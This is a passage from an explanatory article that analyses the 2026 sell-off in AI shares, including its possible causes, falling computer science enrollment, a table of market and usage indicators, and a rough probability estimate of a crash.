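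Revenue is a weaker explanation for October, because the AI companies' results were still strong then. Warren and Gildea estimate that revenue from AI infrastructure covers 143 percent of the yearly cost of the data centers now in service, but some of that revenue comes from AI companies that are spending their investors' money. Revenue would also have to grow by 64 percent a year to cover the data centers that companies have committed to for the next two years, so even a pause in growth would be a problem.

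Cahn, who popularized the comparison of AI spending with AI revenue, thinks investors finally realized that capital spending had reached an unsustainable level. He insists that the technology is improving faster than ever. He invests in young AI companies, so he has a reason to separate AI from the data center boom, but his view explains why the big spenders' shares rose on November 4. If investors thought those companies were building too much, a law that forced them to build less could be good for their shares.

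No single cause explains the whole two-month sell-off. Most plausibly, AI shares were priced for very fast construction and revenue growth, so a threat to either could cause a large fall. Interest rates probably mattered most in October, the election in early November, Nvidia's scandal in mid-November and OpenAI's revenue in December. The evidence is good for the last three causes but thin for interest rates, where it rests mostly on timing.

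### A sign that fits both stories

Enrollment in American computer science programs has been falling, according to the National Student Clearinghouse, which collects data from colleges.

The decline in interest in computer science degrees doesn't necessarily mean that the boom is ending. Interest also collapsed after the dot-com crash, but students may now be avoiding the subject because they expect AI to succeed and write most software. The decline also began before the sell-off, so it can't be a reaction to it.

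Falling enrollment is therefore about as likely in a healthy boom as in a failing one, so it should not change the odds that the boom is ending. Surveying students about why they chose another subject would be more useful than another year of enrollment figures.

### Where the four measures stood in early December

Each measure has its own test for a turn, and the readings below are the latest available by December 5, 2026.

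| Measure | Reading | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Share prices | The Nasdaq-100 briefly fell more than 20 percent below its high; Nvidia lost 46 percent of its value in seven weeks | Unclear until at least autumn 2027 |
| Capital spending | The four largest hyperscalers spent a record $210 billion in the third quarter | Not turned |
| Use | ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users, and 25 percent of American businesses used AI | Not turned |
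| Public approval | The share of Americans more excited than concerned about AI fell from 15 to 10 percent in 2023 and hasn't recovered | Turned in 2023 |

Only one measure has definitely turned, and it did so three years ago. But record spending and growing use are weak evidence against a crash. Railway construction and use both kept growing long after railway shares peaked in 1845, so we would expect AI spending and use to still be growing two months into a crash. Growing use does count against an ending like the AI winters.

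The fall in share prices is more informative, and we can roughly estimate how much it raises the chance of a crash. Before the sell-off, the record of similar run-ups suggested that the chance of AI shares falling by at least 40 percent within two years was higher than usual but well below one in two. Suppose it was 30 percent. Shares can't fall 40 percent without first falling 20 percent, so every crash of that size includes a 20 percent fall. If half of the booms that don't crash also include one, then seeing a 20 percent fall doubles the odds of a crash, and the chance rises to about 46 percent.

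The chance of a crash is 63 percent if only a quarter of those booms have such a fall, and 36 percent if three-quarters do. The true share is probably not small, because technology shares are volatile and the Nasdaq fell that far during the tariff scare of 2025 without a crash following. A crash in AI shares was therefore a serious possibility in early December, perhaps close to an even chance, but the evidence fell well short of making it certain.
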